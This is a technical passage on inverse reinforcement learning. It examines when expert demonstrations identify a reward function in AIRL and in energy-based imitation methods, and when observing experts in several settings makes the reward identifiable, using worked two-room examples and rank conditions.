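Several research groups replaced AIRL's original reinforcement learning algorithm with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old data and adds an entropy bonus, and found that the learned rewards transferred badly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, blame the switch to SAC. They recommend learning the reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains only on fresh data from the current policy, and then using SAC to train a policy in the new environment.

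They argue theoretically that SAC's entropy bonus adds to the learned reward a term that depends on the old policy. But the derivation assumes that the learner has an entropy bonus and the expert does not. AIRL assumes a soft-optimal expert, in which case the same term appears on both sides of the equation and cancels.

A better reason to be careful with SAC is that AIRL's training reward, f − log π, already contains an entropy bonus, so SAC's own bonus counts entropy twice. In the two-room example, if SAC gives entropy a weight of 1, a learner trained on the correct score presses button 1 with probability 0.67 instead of 0.80.

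The experimental results are more persuasive. The team tested five transfers: three between mazes, one from the ordinary ant to the disabled one, and one to an ant with legs twice as long. Learning the reward with PPO and the new policy with SAC worked best overall and came close to SAC trained on the true reward. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly. A low transfer score can therefore result from the training algorithm as much as from a failure to identify the reward. A better algorithm can help AIRL reach its optimum but cannot make that optimum unique.

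### The random-matrix argument

The same paper proposes to replace the linked-states condition with a simpler one. Let **P** be the matrix of transition probabilities averaged over the expert's own choices, I the identity matrix and |S| the number of states. The proposed condition is

rank(**P** − I) = |S| − 1

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this condition necessary and sufficient, and use random matrix theory to argue that it nearly always holds. They draw each row of **P** at random, with all probability distributions equally likely. One singular value of **P** − I is zero and the others approach 1 as the number of states grows, so the rank is |S| − 1 with high probability. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states show the same pattern. They conclude that poor transfer comes from the reinforcement learning algorithm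 rather than AIRL itself.

The condition is the wrong one, though the mathematics may well be right. An expert reveals a state-only reward by choosing between actions that lead to different states, and averaging over the actions removes this information. The derivation starts from an equation that must hold for every action, averages it into one equation per state, and then treats the unknown error in the reward as zero. For any discount factor below 1, the averaged equation has a solution whatever the error is, so it does not restrict the reward.

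Four small environments show that the rank condition is neither sufficient nor necessary:

| Environment | All states linked? | Rank condition holds? | State-only reward identifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms, original wiring | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two rooms, both buttons lead to the other room | No | Yes | No |
| Three rooms, button 2 leads to A or B at random | Yes | Yes | No |
| A middle room with buttons for left, right and stay; the side rooms have no exit | Yes | No | Yes |

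If the expert presses the three buttons equally often, the last row has the same **P** as an example where Zhang, Liu and colleagues say AIRL must fail. But the expert's choices in the middle room reveal the relative values of all three rooms. Since the expert never leaves a side room, the value of each side room also fixes its reward, up to the usual constant. If the middle room instead had a single button with three random outcomes, **P** would be the same but the reward would not be identifiable, so no condition on **P** alone can distinguish the two cases.

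A standard result on Markov chains implies that the rank condition holds whenever the expert can reach every state from every other, so we should expect it to hold in most environments. It holds in the chessboard grid, for example, where AIRL cannot determine how the expert values white squares relative to black ones.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou also recommend PPO followed by SAC, but for a different reason. They argue that reusing old data requires reweighting it, which makes updates noisier. This might explain why some algorithms train poorly, but SAC's standard update does not use such weights.

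### When the true reward depends on the action

All these results assume that the true reward is state-only. Suppose instead that our expert has the button reward and does not care which room it is in. Its policy is the same as before, so AIRL receives the same data and returns the room reward. The learner matches the expert exactly and the discriminator outputs one half for every press, so the mistake doesn't show up in the training results.

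The mistake appears after the electrician swaps the wires. AIRL's reward then predicts the wrong room, while a copy of the old policy predicts the right one. AIRL's advantage over GAIL in the maze and ant experiments therefore depends on the experts' goals having concerned position or motion more than particular actions.

In some cases the data can show that the state-only assumption is false. Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward can explain a policy if and only if some function v satisfies

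λ [log π(a | s) − log π(a₀ | s)] = γ Σₛ′ [P(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a₀)] v(s′)

for every state s and action a, where a₀ is a fixed reference action. The left side is how much the expert prefers a to a₀. The right side is how much better the states that a leads to are, so the equation requires that differences in destination explain every preference.

In the two-room example, with button 2 as the reference, this requires the log-odds of pressing button 1 to equal 0.9 × (v(A) − v(B)) in both rooms. An expert who presses it with probability 0.8 in both rooms meets this requirement. If the probability were 0.8 in A and 0.6 in B, v(A) − v(B) would have to equal both 1.540 and 0.451, so we could reject every state-only reward.

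Estimated probabilities will rarely satisfy the equations exactly, even if the assumption is true, so we need to allow for sampling error. After 10,000 visits to each room, the difference between the two log-odds has a standard error of about 0.035, so the gap of 0.98 in this example would be far too large to be explained by sampling error.

If the test fails, Cao and colleagues suggest choosing v by least squares, which minimises the reward's dependence on actions. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, this gives v(A) − v(B) = 0.995, with a bonus of 0.49 for button 1 in room A and a penalty of 0.49 for it in room B. The resulting reward reproduces the behaviour exactly, but the expert's true reward may depend more on actions, since minimising that dependence is a convention.

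Larger environments usually provide more checks. In the 100-cell maze with four moves per cell, the 300 equations have only 100 unknown values, so most rewards that depend on the action would fail the test. The rewards that pass are those that differ from some state-only reward by potential shaping under the current dynamics, and some of them describe ordinary preferences.

A robot on a grid might get a reward of 1 for choosing "north", −1 for choosing "south" and 0 for the other two moves. Away from the edges, a robot rewarded instead for its position, with the reward rising by 0.111 for each row further north, would have exactly the same preferences between moves if the soft values followed the same pattern across the grid. We can tell the two rewards apart only where the moves stop having their usual effect. At the northern wall, choosing "north" leaves the robot where it is, so a robot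 that still chooses it as often as before cannot be doing so just to get further north.

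## Is the expert's energy function the same thing as its reward?

An energy function describes how common something is, and a reward function describes what the expert wants. In a deterministic environment without discounting, the energy of a whole path is minus its total reward. Several recent methods instead learn an energy for single steps and use it as a reward. This can train capable imitators, but the energy is generally not the expert's reward, and an agent that maximises it may not even behave like the expert.

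### Three energies

A density determines its energy up to an additive constant, so "the expert's energy" is ambiguous until we specify the density. The literature uses the term for the energies of at least three different densities.

The energy of a path τ is −log p(τ), which leaves open how the total reward divides among the steps.

The energy of an action in a given state is −log π(a | s). Each state has its own normalising constant, so adding a different constant to the energies in each state leaves the policy unchanged. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, point out that for a soft-optimal expert this energy is the negative soft advantage divided by λ, −(Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ, which already accounts for future rewards. We can recover the reward from this energy only after choosing a soft value for each state.

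The energy of the occupancy measure is −log ρ(s, a), where ρ(s, a) is the share of discounted time that the expert spends in state s taking action a. This share is d(s)π(a | s), the time spent in the state multiplied by the probability of the action, so the occupancy energy is

−log ρ(s, a) = −log π(a | s) − log d(s)

It is the action energy plus a term that is larger for states the expert seldom visits.

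If we know the dynamics and the starting distribution, the policy determines all three densities, so none of the energies can contain information about the reward that the policy lacks.

Suppose the expert in the two-room example starts in room A with probability 0.8. It is then in A with probability 0.8 at every later step, and the four occupancies are 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. The table compares the results of using minus the action energy or minus the occupancy energy as a reward with the results for the two rewards from earlier sections.

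| Reward | Button 1 in A | Button 2 in A | Button 1 in B | Button 2 in B | Resulting chance of pressing button 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room reward | 1.540 | 1.540 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Button reward | 1.386 | 0 | 1.386 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Minus the action energy | −0.223 | −1.609 | −0.223 | −1.609 | 0.80 |
| Minus the occupancy energy | −0.446 | −1.833 | −1.833 | −3.219 | 0.93 |

The first three rows are compatible rewards. The last is not, yet it is the one that Energy-Based Imitation Learning uses.

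### Score matching

Score matching fits an energy without estimating the constant Z because it uses the score, the gradient of the log-density. Since log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z and Z does not depend on x, the score is −∇E(x).

The denoising version adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each data point x to get a noisy point y, then trains a network to guess x from y. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is y + σ²∇ log p(y), where p is the density of the noisy points. In other words, the best guess moves y towards places where the data are denser. If a neural network represents E, its guess is y − σ²∇E(y), and we train it to minimise the sum over the data of

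‖x − y + σ²∇E(y)‖²

The result is the energy of the noisy data, a blurred version of the energy we want. Adding less noise reduces the blur, but the network is then trained on few points far from the demonstrations and learns little about the energy there.

The method needs gradients, so it applies to continuous quantities such as joint angles. In the two-room example we would estimate the occupancies by counting.

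### Imitation in two stages

*Energy-Based Imitation Learning* (EBIL; Liu, He and colleagues, 2021) uses score matching to avoid adversarial training. It first learns the energy E(s, a) of the expert's occupancy measure from the demonstrations, then uses −E as the reward in an ordinary algorithm that maximizes reward plus entropy. Keeping the reward fixed while the policy learns removes a major source of instability.

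The justification starts from the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learner's occupancy measure ρ_π and the expert's ρ_E. Substituting the energy for −log ρ_E gives

D(ρ_π ‖ ρ_E) = E_π[E(s, a)] − H(π) − H(d_π) + constant

Here H(π) is the average entropy of the learner's action choices and H(d_π) is the entropy of the distribution of states it visits. Liu and colleagues drop the last entropy, which leaves an upper bound:

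D(ρ_π ‖ ρ_E) ≤ E_π[E(s, a)] − H(π) + constant

Minimising the right-hand side is the same as maximising expected reward plus policy entropy, with −E as the reward.

With a finite number of states, H(d_π) is never negative, so the inequality holds. With continuous states, which all the paper's experiments have, the entropy of a density can be arbitrarily negative, so dropping it no longer gives an upper bound.

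Even where the bound holds, the policy that minimises it need not be the one that minimises the divergence.

### A worked check

In the two-room example, minus the occupancy energy gives a premium of log 4 = 1.386 for pressing button 1 and another premium of 1.386 for being in room A. Pressing button 1 earns the first premium now and the second one step later, so the soft-optimal log-odds are

1.386 + 0.9 × 1.386 = 2.634

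The learner's odds of pressing button 1 are 4 × 4^0.9 = 13.9 to 1, so it presses button 1 with probability 0.933 instead of 0.8. This is the exact optimum for perfectly learned energies and unlimited training, so more data cannot correct the error.

The reward counts the same preference twice. The expert is often in room A because it often presses button 1, but the occupancy energy gives separate credit for being in room A and for pressing button 1.

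Calculating the bound directly, without the constant (which is zero if ρ sums to one), gives 0.50 for a learner that copies the expert and 0.40 for the learner that presses button 1 with probability 0.933. The true divergence is 0 for the first learner and 0.13 for the second, so minimising the bound moves the learner away from a perfect copy.

The answer also depends on where episodes begin. If they always begin in room B, the expert has the same preferences and policy but spends only 72 percent of its discounted time in A, and the same method gives a probability of 0.90.

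Under Cao and colleagues' condition for identifying a state-only reward, adding a state-only term to a reward preserves the soft-optimal policy only if the term is constant. The occupancy reward is the compatible reward log π_E plus the state-only term log d_E, so under this condition it reproduces the expert only if the expert visits every state equally often.

Liu and colleagues mention that the problem can be avoided by normalising exp(−E(s, a)) over the actions in each state, which gives the expert's policy directly. In room A, this is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.16) = 0.8. They expect the normalisation to be difficult with continuous or high-dimensional actions. Kim, Jindal and colleagues (2020), in *Imitation with Neural Density Models*, add that this method amounts to copying the expert's actions by supervised learning, so small errors can still compound.

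### Putting the state entropy back

Kim and colleagues had already written the divergence in its exact form. The log-occupancy is the right reward for imitation if the learner also maximises the entropy of its whole occupancy measure, so that it spreads out over states as well as actions. In the two-room example, adding this entropy term restores the probability of 0.8, because the divergence is zero only when the learner copies the expert.

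The occupancy entropy is hard to maximise because the learner's density over states is unknown. Kim and colleagues derive a lower bound for it, made up of the policy entropy and the mutual information between consecutive states, which measures how well one state predicts the next. Their method, Neural Density Imitation, gives the mutual information an adjustable weight.

Their experiments on five simulated robots varied the weight of this part. With the weight close to zero, the method is nearly the same as EBIL's second stage. At that setting, the imitator of the Half-Cheetah expert scored 5,697, well above the expert's 4,142. Its policy had a divergence of 0.32 from the expert's, on a scale where a random policy has 1. A moderate weight brought the score down to 4,511 and the divergence to 0.17. The average divergence fell for all five robots, though for some the change was smaller than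 the variation between runs. Too large a weight made both imitation and task performance much worse.

Kim and colleagues attribute the high scores to the imitator concentrating on the expert's most common behaviour. The learner in the worked check also does this, pressing the expert's favourite button more often than the expert does. This may be welcome if the aim is a high score, but it is a failure of imitation.

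They also found that their learned log-density rose with forward speed, the main component of the true reward, on four of the five robots, even for randomly drawn states. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the method recovered the reward. A fast runner spends most of its time at high speed, so the density is high there. Beyond the expert's top speed, the true density falls while the true reward keeps rising.

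### What the EBIL experiments measured

Liu and colleagues first tested their method, EBIL, on an agent moving along a line from position 0 to about 10. The expert moves an average of 0.25 per step until it reaches 5, then 0.75 per step. From 40 demonstrations, EBIL learned a reward that matched the density of the expert's behaviour, and its policy approached the expert's quickly and steadily. GAIL reached a comparable policy but trained more slowly and less stably.

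The EBIL policy varied less than the expert's. Liu and colleagues call this a good property because an optimal policy without an entropy bonus is usually deterministic. But the lower variation is an error for a method meant to recover the expert's policy, and the worked check predicts an error in this direction.

This task also shows why frequency is a poor guide to preference. The expert takes three times as many steps per unit of distance in the first half as in the second. Ignoring discounting, its log-occupancy is therefore about 1.1 higher in the first half, so the learner receives more reward per step there, even though the expert is only passing through.

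Liu and colleagues met a similar problem in a two-dimensional task, where they drew 4,000 points along a desired route and used the energy of those points as the reward. The agent moved back and forth near its starting position, and followed the route only after they added a bonus for exploring along one axis. The missing state entropy would have rewarded the agent for spreading out along the route.

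On five simulated control tasks with imperfect demonstrations, EBIL scored highest on four:

| Task | EBIL | GAIL | AIRL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 472 | 300 | 287 | 1,515 |
| Hopper | 1,041 | 1,673 | 127 | 1,407 |
| Walker2d | 2,335 | 329 | 216 | 2,637 |
| Swimmer | 58 | 24 | −13 | 122 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 8,988 | 327 | 77 | 6,129 |

These scores were measured after training, and Liu and colleagues say the adversarial methods sometimes did well earlier and then deteriorated. In a second comparison, which used better demonstrations and the best version of each policy, EBIL scored higher than the adversarial methods on LunarLander but clearly lower on the harder tasks. On Hopper it scored 2,402, against 3,399 for AIRL and 3,118 for GAIL.

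The scores are weak evidence of whether the learned energy is right. In the control tasks, the reward was the energy rescaled to between 0 and 1, which brings back the bias of always-positive rewards in tasks where falling ends the episode. Liu and colleagues state that rescaling leaves the optimum unchanged, but it does change a soft-optimal policy unless the temperature changes too. Halving the occupancy reward in the two-room example, for instance, lowers the probability of pressing button 1 from 0.93 to 0.79.

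They also found that the agent sometimes learned better from a half-trained energy network than from a fully trained one, because the half-trained network's rewards were smoother. So the most accurate energy function is not always the most useful training signal.

### Two sides of the same coin?

Liu and colleagues conclude that EBIL and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning are "two sides of the same coin". They are right that learning the energy without estimating the partition function Z removes the need to alternate between updating the reward and updating the policy.

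Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and EBIL learn different energies. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning fits per-step rewards whose sum is minus the energy of a path. EBIL learns the energy of a single state-action pair from how often that pair occurs. Adding up EBIL's rewards along a path does not give the path's log-probability, because every step contributes an extra log d_E(s).

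The paper's first supporting argument is that minimising the divergence between path distributions is equivalent to minimising the divergence between occupancy measures. A perfect copy of the expert does minimise both. However, the proof ends with maximising the path model's reward plus entropy, whereas EBIL maximises a different reward plus entropy.

An appendix makes the stronger claim that the expert's policy is the optimum of EBIL's objective. The proof treats the upper bound as if it were equal to the divergence, and the two-room example is a counterexample to the claim.

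### Did adversarial inverse reinforcement learning miss the energy?

In the task on a line, AIRL learned a good policy, but a map of its reward looked inverted, with low values where the expert's behaviour was most common. Liu and colleagues write that AIRL and related methods "do not actually recover the energy", meaning the energy of the occupancy measure.

They give two reasons. The first is that AIRL's score f, unlike the discriminator of Finn and colleagues, does not separate out the constant Z. This matters little because an energy is only defined up to a constant. The second is that AIRL trains its policy on f − log π, which contains an entropy term. When they plotted f alone, the map looked more reasonable, and they describe f as an approximation of the energy.

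Once the learner matches the expert, f − log π is zero for everything the expert does. A plot of it therefore shows mostly leftover training errors and the network's extrapolation to unfamiliar behaviour, which explains the inverted map.

Fu and colleagues claimed that f converges to the expert's log-policy, which is minus the action energy. They never claimed that it would yield the occupancy energy, so Liu and colleagues' statement is correct but does not identify a fault. If f did converge to the log-occupancy, a policy retrained on it would press button 1 with probability 0.93.

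The term log d_E(s) also appears in AIRL's scores during training, but −log d_π(s) cancels it once the learner matches the expert. EBIL's fixed reward has no term that cancels log d_E(s), so it remains.

### Energies of movement

*Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (Diwan, Urain and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to recordings of people moving, where the expert's actions are unknown. Its energy describes transitions from one state to the next. In the two-room example, each transition reveals which button the expert pressed, so the energy would again be the occupancy energy.

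NEAR learns the energy at several noise levels. Training starts with the most blurred version because an untrained agent moves so unlike the recordings that a sharp energy gives it no useful guidance. The method switches to a sharper version when the agent's average return rises by a set percentage, and switches back if the return falls.

Diwan and colleagues compared NEAR with an adversarial method, Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), on six humanoid movements. NEAR matched the smoothness of the recordings more closely on four of the six. AMP had a smaller body-position error on four, and the two tied on walking. NEAR did worse when only one recording was available. For a stylised "mummy walk", its position error was 0.66, compared with 0.41 for AMP. Estimating a density from so little data is harder than training a classifier.

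The annealing helped with holding a crane pose but made little difference to walking and running. Near the end of training, switching to a sharper energy often made the reward drop suddenly, because some of the agent's movements then fell outside the region where the new energy was reliable.

NEAR's reward is a training signal, and we should not read it as an estimate of what the expert wanted. It changes with the noise level, and the method rescales it according to the agent's recent returns. Diwan and colleagues report that agents tend to get stuck in poor behaviour when the recordings contain a transition and its reverse equally often. An agent receives a density-based reward for going back and forth between two common states, whereas potential-based shaping rewards would cancel around the loop.

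### Hidden rewards in diffusion policies

Many robots now learn from demonstrations with a diffusion policy, which starts from a random action and removes noise from it step by step until it resembles what the expert would do in the current state. The network that removes the noise learns the score of the expert's action distribution. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that this score already contains information about the expert's reward, and presents a method called EnergyFlow.

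They assume that the expert is soft-optimal with temperature α. Its log-policy is then (Q − V)/α, and V disappears when we take the gradient with respect to the action, because it depends only on the state:

∇ₐ Q(s, a) = α ∇ₐ log π(a | s)

The score therefore gives the slope of Q across actions. An energy whose negative gradient equals the score must satisfy

E(a, s) = −Q(s, a)/α + c(s)

where c(s) is an unknown number for each state. This is the action energy, and c(s) is the separate constant that a conditional density leaves open in each state. Ji and colleagues say openly that their analysis recovers the soft advantage, or Q up to such a constant, and not the immediate reward.

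An ordinary diffusion network outputs vectors that may not be the gradient of any single function. The implied preferences could then be circular, with action 1 better than action 2, 2 better than 3, and 3 better than 1. EnergyFlow avoids this by having the network output one number, the energy, and computing the score as the energy's gradient. If the score is wrong by at most η everywhere, the energy difference between two actions in the same state is wrong by at most η times the distance between them.

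The constant c(s) does not affect which action looks best in a given state, but it matters when an agent adds up rewards over time, because the agent can then seek out states where c(s) is favourable. Suppose c(s) is zero in the two-room example and the expert has the room reward, so that −E equals Q. Using Q as the reward counts future rewards twice, and the new policy presses button 1 with probability 0.94.

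Ji and colleagues note that such an offset is generally not potential shaping and can change the optimal policy. They remove it by taking −E and subtracting its average over random reference actions in the same state. This centred reward no longer depends on c(s), but it sets each state's average reward over the reference actions to zero by convention. In the two-room example, with both buttons as the reference actions, the centred reward is 0.693 for button 1 and −0.693 for button 2. This is the button reward minus a constant, so it recovers 0.8.

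Centring does not always give a compatible reward. If the expert pressed button 1 with probability 0.8 in room A and 0.6 in room B, a soft-optimal agent trained on the centred reward would press it with probabilities 0.83 and 0.65. Subtracting log Σₐ exp(−E(a, s)) instead of the average would always give a compatible reward, but that reward is the trivial one, log π(a | s).

EnergyFlow works well as an imitation method. It succeeded in 93.8 percent of trials on five simulated manipulation tasks, compared with 91.2 percent for a standard diffusion policy, 66.5 percent for NEAR and 61.7 percent for EBIL. On a second set of five tasks, it succeeded in 92.5 percent of trials, compared with 90.7 percent for the diffusion policy.

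Ji and colleagues also trained new policies from the learned reward on two of the tasks. Policies trained on the centred reward did nearly as well as those trained on a detailed hand-written reward. The raw energy stopped helping early. They attribute this to agents staying in common states instead of making progress. The arbitrary c(s) could also be a cause, which would explain why centring helped.

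These results show that the energy is a useful guide in the environment where the expert acted, but EnergyFlow's theorem implies that the method cannot resolve the shaping ambiguity. The room reward and the button reward lead to the same action distribution, so EnergyFlow returns the same centred reward for both. If the expert had the room reward, this returned reward is wrong after the electrician swaps the wires. The generalisation tests could not reveal this error because they changed the starting positions but not the dynamics.

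## Can watching the expert in several settings identify the reward?

Observing the expert in one setting leaves one number per state undetermined, because each action's Q-value combines its immediate reward with the value of the states it leads to. A second setting can separate the two. If the discount factor or the dynamics change while the reward stays the same, the two policies together often determine the reward up to a constant. In some natural cases they don't, and in others they do in principle but require far more data than is ordinarily available.

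### An impatient expert

Suppose a second, impatient expert has the same two rooms and the same reward as the original, patient expert, but a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9. A reward for being in room A arrives one step after the press, so it influences the impatient expert less, while a reward for pressing button 1 arrives immediately and influences both experts equally.

If both experts have the room reward, the impatient expert's log-odds of pressing button 1 are 0.5 × 1.540 = 0.770, so it presses button 1 with probability 0.684. If both have the button reward, the log-odds stay at 1.386 and the probability at 0.8. Observing this one new probability is enough to tell the two rewards apart.

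It also picks out a single point on the line of compatible rewards. The experts give us two equations:

button premium + 0.9 × room premium = patient expert's log-odds

button premium + 0.5 × room premium = impatient expert's log-odds

Subtracting them shows that the room premium is the difference in log-odds divided by 0.4. If the impatient expert's probability is 0.684, the room premium is (1.386 − 0.770)/0.4 = 1.540 and the button premium is zero.

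### The general result

Cao and colleagues generalise this to any pair of settings with the same states and actions. Let one setting have discount factor γ and dynamics P, and the other γ̃ and P̃. The pair is value-distinguishing if the equation

w(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σₛ′ P̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′)

can hold for every state and action only when at least one of the functions w and w̃ is constant. The left side is a change to the reward that has no effect on behaviour in the original setting, and the right side is a change that has no effect in the new one. The definition therefore requires that only a constant can be added to the reward without affecting behaviour in either setting.

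Their theorem is that if two soft-optimal experts share a reward and their settings are value-distinguishing, at most one reward fits both policies, up to a constant. To prove this, suppose r and r′ both fit both policies. For the original setting, we already know that r′ − r = w(s) − γ Σ P w, where w is the difference between the soft values under the two rewards. For the new setting, r′ − r = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ P̃ w̃, where w̃ is the corresponding difference there. Setting these expressions equal gives the equation in the definition of value-distinguishing, so either w or w̃ is constant. Then r′ − r is also constant, equal to (1 − γ)c if w = c and to (1 − γ̃)c if w̃ = c.

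To compute the reward, we write it once in terms of each policy and set the two expressions equal:

λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) = λ log π̃(a | s) + ṽ(s) − γ̃ Σₛ′ P̃(s′ | s, a) ṽ(s′)

These are linear equations in the unknown soft values v and ṽ. Once we have solved them, either side gives the reward.

The patient and impatient experts are a value-distinguishing pair. Each button leads to the same room from either room, so subtracting room B's equation from room A's for the same button gives w(A) − w(B) = w̃(A) − w̃(B). Subtracting button 2's equation from button 1's for the same room gives 0.9(w(A) − w(B)) = 0.5(w̃(A) − w̃(B)). Both can hold only if w(A) = w(B) and w̃(A) = w̃(B), as the condition requires.

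Swapping the wires also works, even with the discount factor unchanged. The last equation then becomes 0.9(w(A) − w(B)) = −0.9(w̃(A) − w̃(B)), so both differences must again be zero. We could not predict how the expert would respond to the electrician's change, but we can identify the reward by watching the response.

### Testing whether two settings are different enough

The definition is awkward to check directly in a large problem, but Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) reduce it to a rank calculation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For each action a, let Tₐ and T̃ₐ be the matrices of next-state probabilities in the two settings. Placing I − γTₐ and I − γ̃T̃ₐ side by side for each action, then stacking the results, gives a matrix with 2|S| columns. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if this matrix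 has rank 2|S| − 1. The rank cannot be higher, because adding a constant to the reward never changes either policy. For the patient and impatient experts, the matrix has four columns and rank 3, so their policies identify the reward up to a constant.

In practice we have to estimate the dynamics, and a tiny error can change a matrix's rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a version with a safety margin. Suppose every estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one in the spectral norm, a measure of how much a matrix can stretch a vector. If σ is the second smallest singular value of the estimated stacked matrix, the true matrix passes the test whenever

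σ > ε √(2|A|) max(γ, γ̃)

In our example σ is 0.326, so the test tolerates errors of up to 0.18. If the impatient expert's discount factor were 0.89 instead of 0.5, σ would be 0.0075 and the test would tolerate errors of only up to 0.004.

Cao and colleagues tested the idea on the random problem with 10 states and 5 actions in which a single policy had failed to reveal the reward. When they added a second policy, for a discount factor of 0.25, to the original one for 0.95, the same kind of fitting recovered the reward up to a constant from all six starting points, with errors about a tenth as large. They did not check whether the pair was value-distinguishing. Rolland and colleagues ran their rank test on 100 random problems with 18 states and 5 actions, and all passed.

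Rolland and colleagues also recovered a reward that depended on actions as well as states. Their expert moved around a grid of 100 squares, where going up gave a reward of 0 and going left, down or right gave −10, −20 or −30 respectively. They used the expert's policies from two versions of the grid, one where 20 percent of moves went to a random neighbouring square and one where 40 percent did. A method that assumes a state-only reward would have recovered the wrong reward.

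### When only the discount factor differs

Observing the expert under two distinct discount factors is enough to identify the reward in some environments but not all, a limit that Cao and colleagues' abstract omits. They prove the result for a one-dimensional linear system with Gaussian noise and quadratic rewards, as long as the action affects the average next state. For finite problems, Rolland and colleagues show that two discount factors identify the reward exactly when the dynamics meet Cao and colleagues' condition for identifying a state-only reward from one expert. A second discount factor can therefore replace the assumption that the reward is state-only, but it cannot make up for actions that have too little effect.

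The three-room example therefore stays ambiguous. However patient the expert is, it cannot aim for A rather than B, so we have to change the odds of button 2 to learn which it prefers.

### What no number of experts can reveal

Some rewards remain ambiguous however many settings we observe. An exogenous variable is a part of the state whose next value depends only on its present value, not on the agent's actions or the rest of the state. For example, the weather is exogenous for a driver, and the stock market is exogenous for a small investor. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes an exogenous variable, the reward cannot be identified up to a constant from any number of experts, even if the variable behaves differently in each expert's setting.

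Suppose we add 5 to a driver's reward on every rainy day. The driver cannot influence how often it rains, so the bonus changes no decision, whatever the roads, climate or discount factor. We therefore cannot learn whether the driver likes rain, though we can still learn whether the driver dislikes motorways more in the rain, because that affects the choice of route.

The chessboard grid has the same problem. If every move takes the agent to a square of the other colour, the colour of its square is an exogenous variable, and no set of experts who can only make such moves can reveal a general preference for white squares.

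Economic models often contain exogenous variables, such as productivity in models of investment. Rolland and colleagues studied a standard model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates at random. The model has 20 levels of capital and 20 of productivity, giving 400 states, so identification requires a rank of 799. The rank was 552 for two settings that differed only in how volatile productivity was. A separate bonus for each productivity level explains only 19 of the 247 missing dimensions, so most of the ambiguity arose because the two settings were too similar. The recovered reward can still predict behaviour in some new settings, and Rolland and colleagues give a test for which ones.

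### When the test passes but the data are not enough

If a pair of settings barely passes the rank test, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward. In the two-room example, we estimate the room premium by dividing the difference in log-odds by the difference in discount factors. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, we divide by 0.01, which multiplies every sampling error by 100.

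The table compares four possible second settings, all of which pass the test. We calculated the standard errors assuming that the true reward is the room reward, with a premium of 1.540, and that we record 10,000 presses in each setting.

| Second setting | Chance of button 1 with the room reward | Chance of button 1 with the button reward | Angle between the settings | Standard error of the room premium |
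|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.89 | 0.798 | 0.800 | 0.3° | 3.5 |
| Discount factor 0.5 | 0.684 | 0.800 | 15° | 0.08 |
| Discount factor 0 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 42° | 0.04 |
| Wires swapped, discount factor 0.9 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 84° | 0.02 |

With a discount factor of 0.89, we could not even tell whether the expert likes or dislikes room A. We would need about 1,800 times as many presses to match the precision of the second row.

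The angles come from *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024). In each setting, the changes to the reward that leave behaviour the same form a subspace of the space of all rewards. Any two of these subspaces share the constant direction. The second principal angle is the smallest angle between them apart from that shared direction, and it measures how close they come to sharing another. If this angle is small, some non-constant change to the reward barely affects either expert. The rank test checks only that the angle is not zero.

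Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example where the learned reward is the exact opposite of the true one. The expert moves between states 0 and 1 and receives a reward of 1 for each step in state 1. In the first setting, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the expert does. In the second, this probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it by a small amount β. The two settings pass the rank test for any β above zero. But the expert has no influence in the first setting and almost none in the second, so it acts almost at random in both. A reward of −1 for state 1 therefore fits the expert's policy perfectly in the first setting and almost perfectly in the second.

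The mistake becomes costly when the agent gains some control. Suppose that in state 0 it can either stay or move to state 1 for good. An agent trained on the reversed reward usually stays in state 0, and under the true reward it scores 4.81 less than the best policy, averaged over the two starting states. (The formula printed for this environment in the paper contains a slip, and the figure of 4.81 belongs to the version described here.)

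Their main theorem bounds the damage. Suppose each expert's policy is within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward. Then in any new environment, a policy trained on that reward loses at most

ε̂ / (C sin²(θ/2))

where θ is the second principal angle and C depends on the problem. Halving a small angle therefore makes the guarantee about four times weaker. The constant can be very unfavourable, because with the usual entropy bonus the bound grows exponentially as the temperature falls. This is a worst case, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open how far it can be improved.

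The pattern appeared in their experiments. They learned a reward from two experts on a grid, one pushed north by the wind and the other east. Stronger winds increased the angle between the settings, and the learned reward was then closer to the true one. It also transferred better to a grid with a south wind and to a windless grid with relabelled actions.

### Letting the learner choose the settings

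If the choice of settings matters this much, a learner that can choose them has an advantage. Amin and Singh study an extreme case in which the learner can impose any dynamics. Their expert always takes the best action, and its reward depends only on the state. The expert's actions show only how its options compare, so the learner has to choose dynamics that make those comparisons informative.

The method first finds the best and worst states. It pairs up the states and lets the expert either stay in its current state or switch to the partner state, and the expert's choice shows which of the two it prefers. One environment can test all the pairs at once, so a knockout tournament among 100 states takes about seven environments to find the best state and another seven to find the worst.

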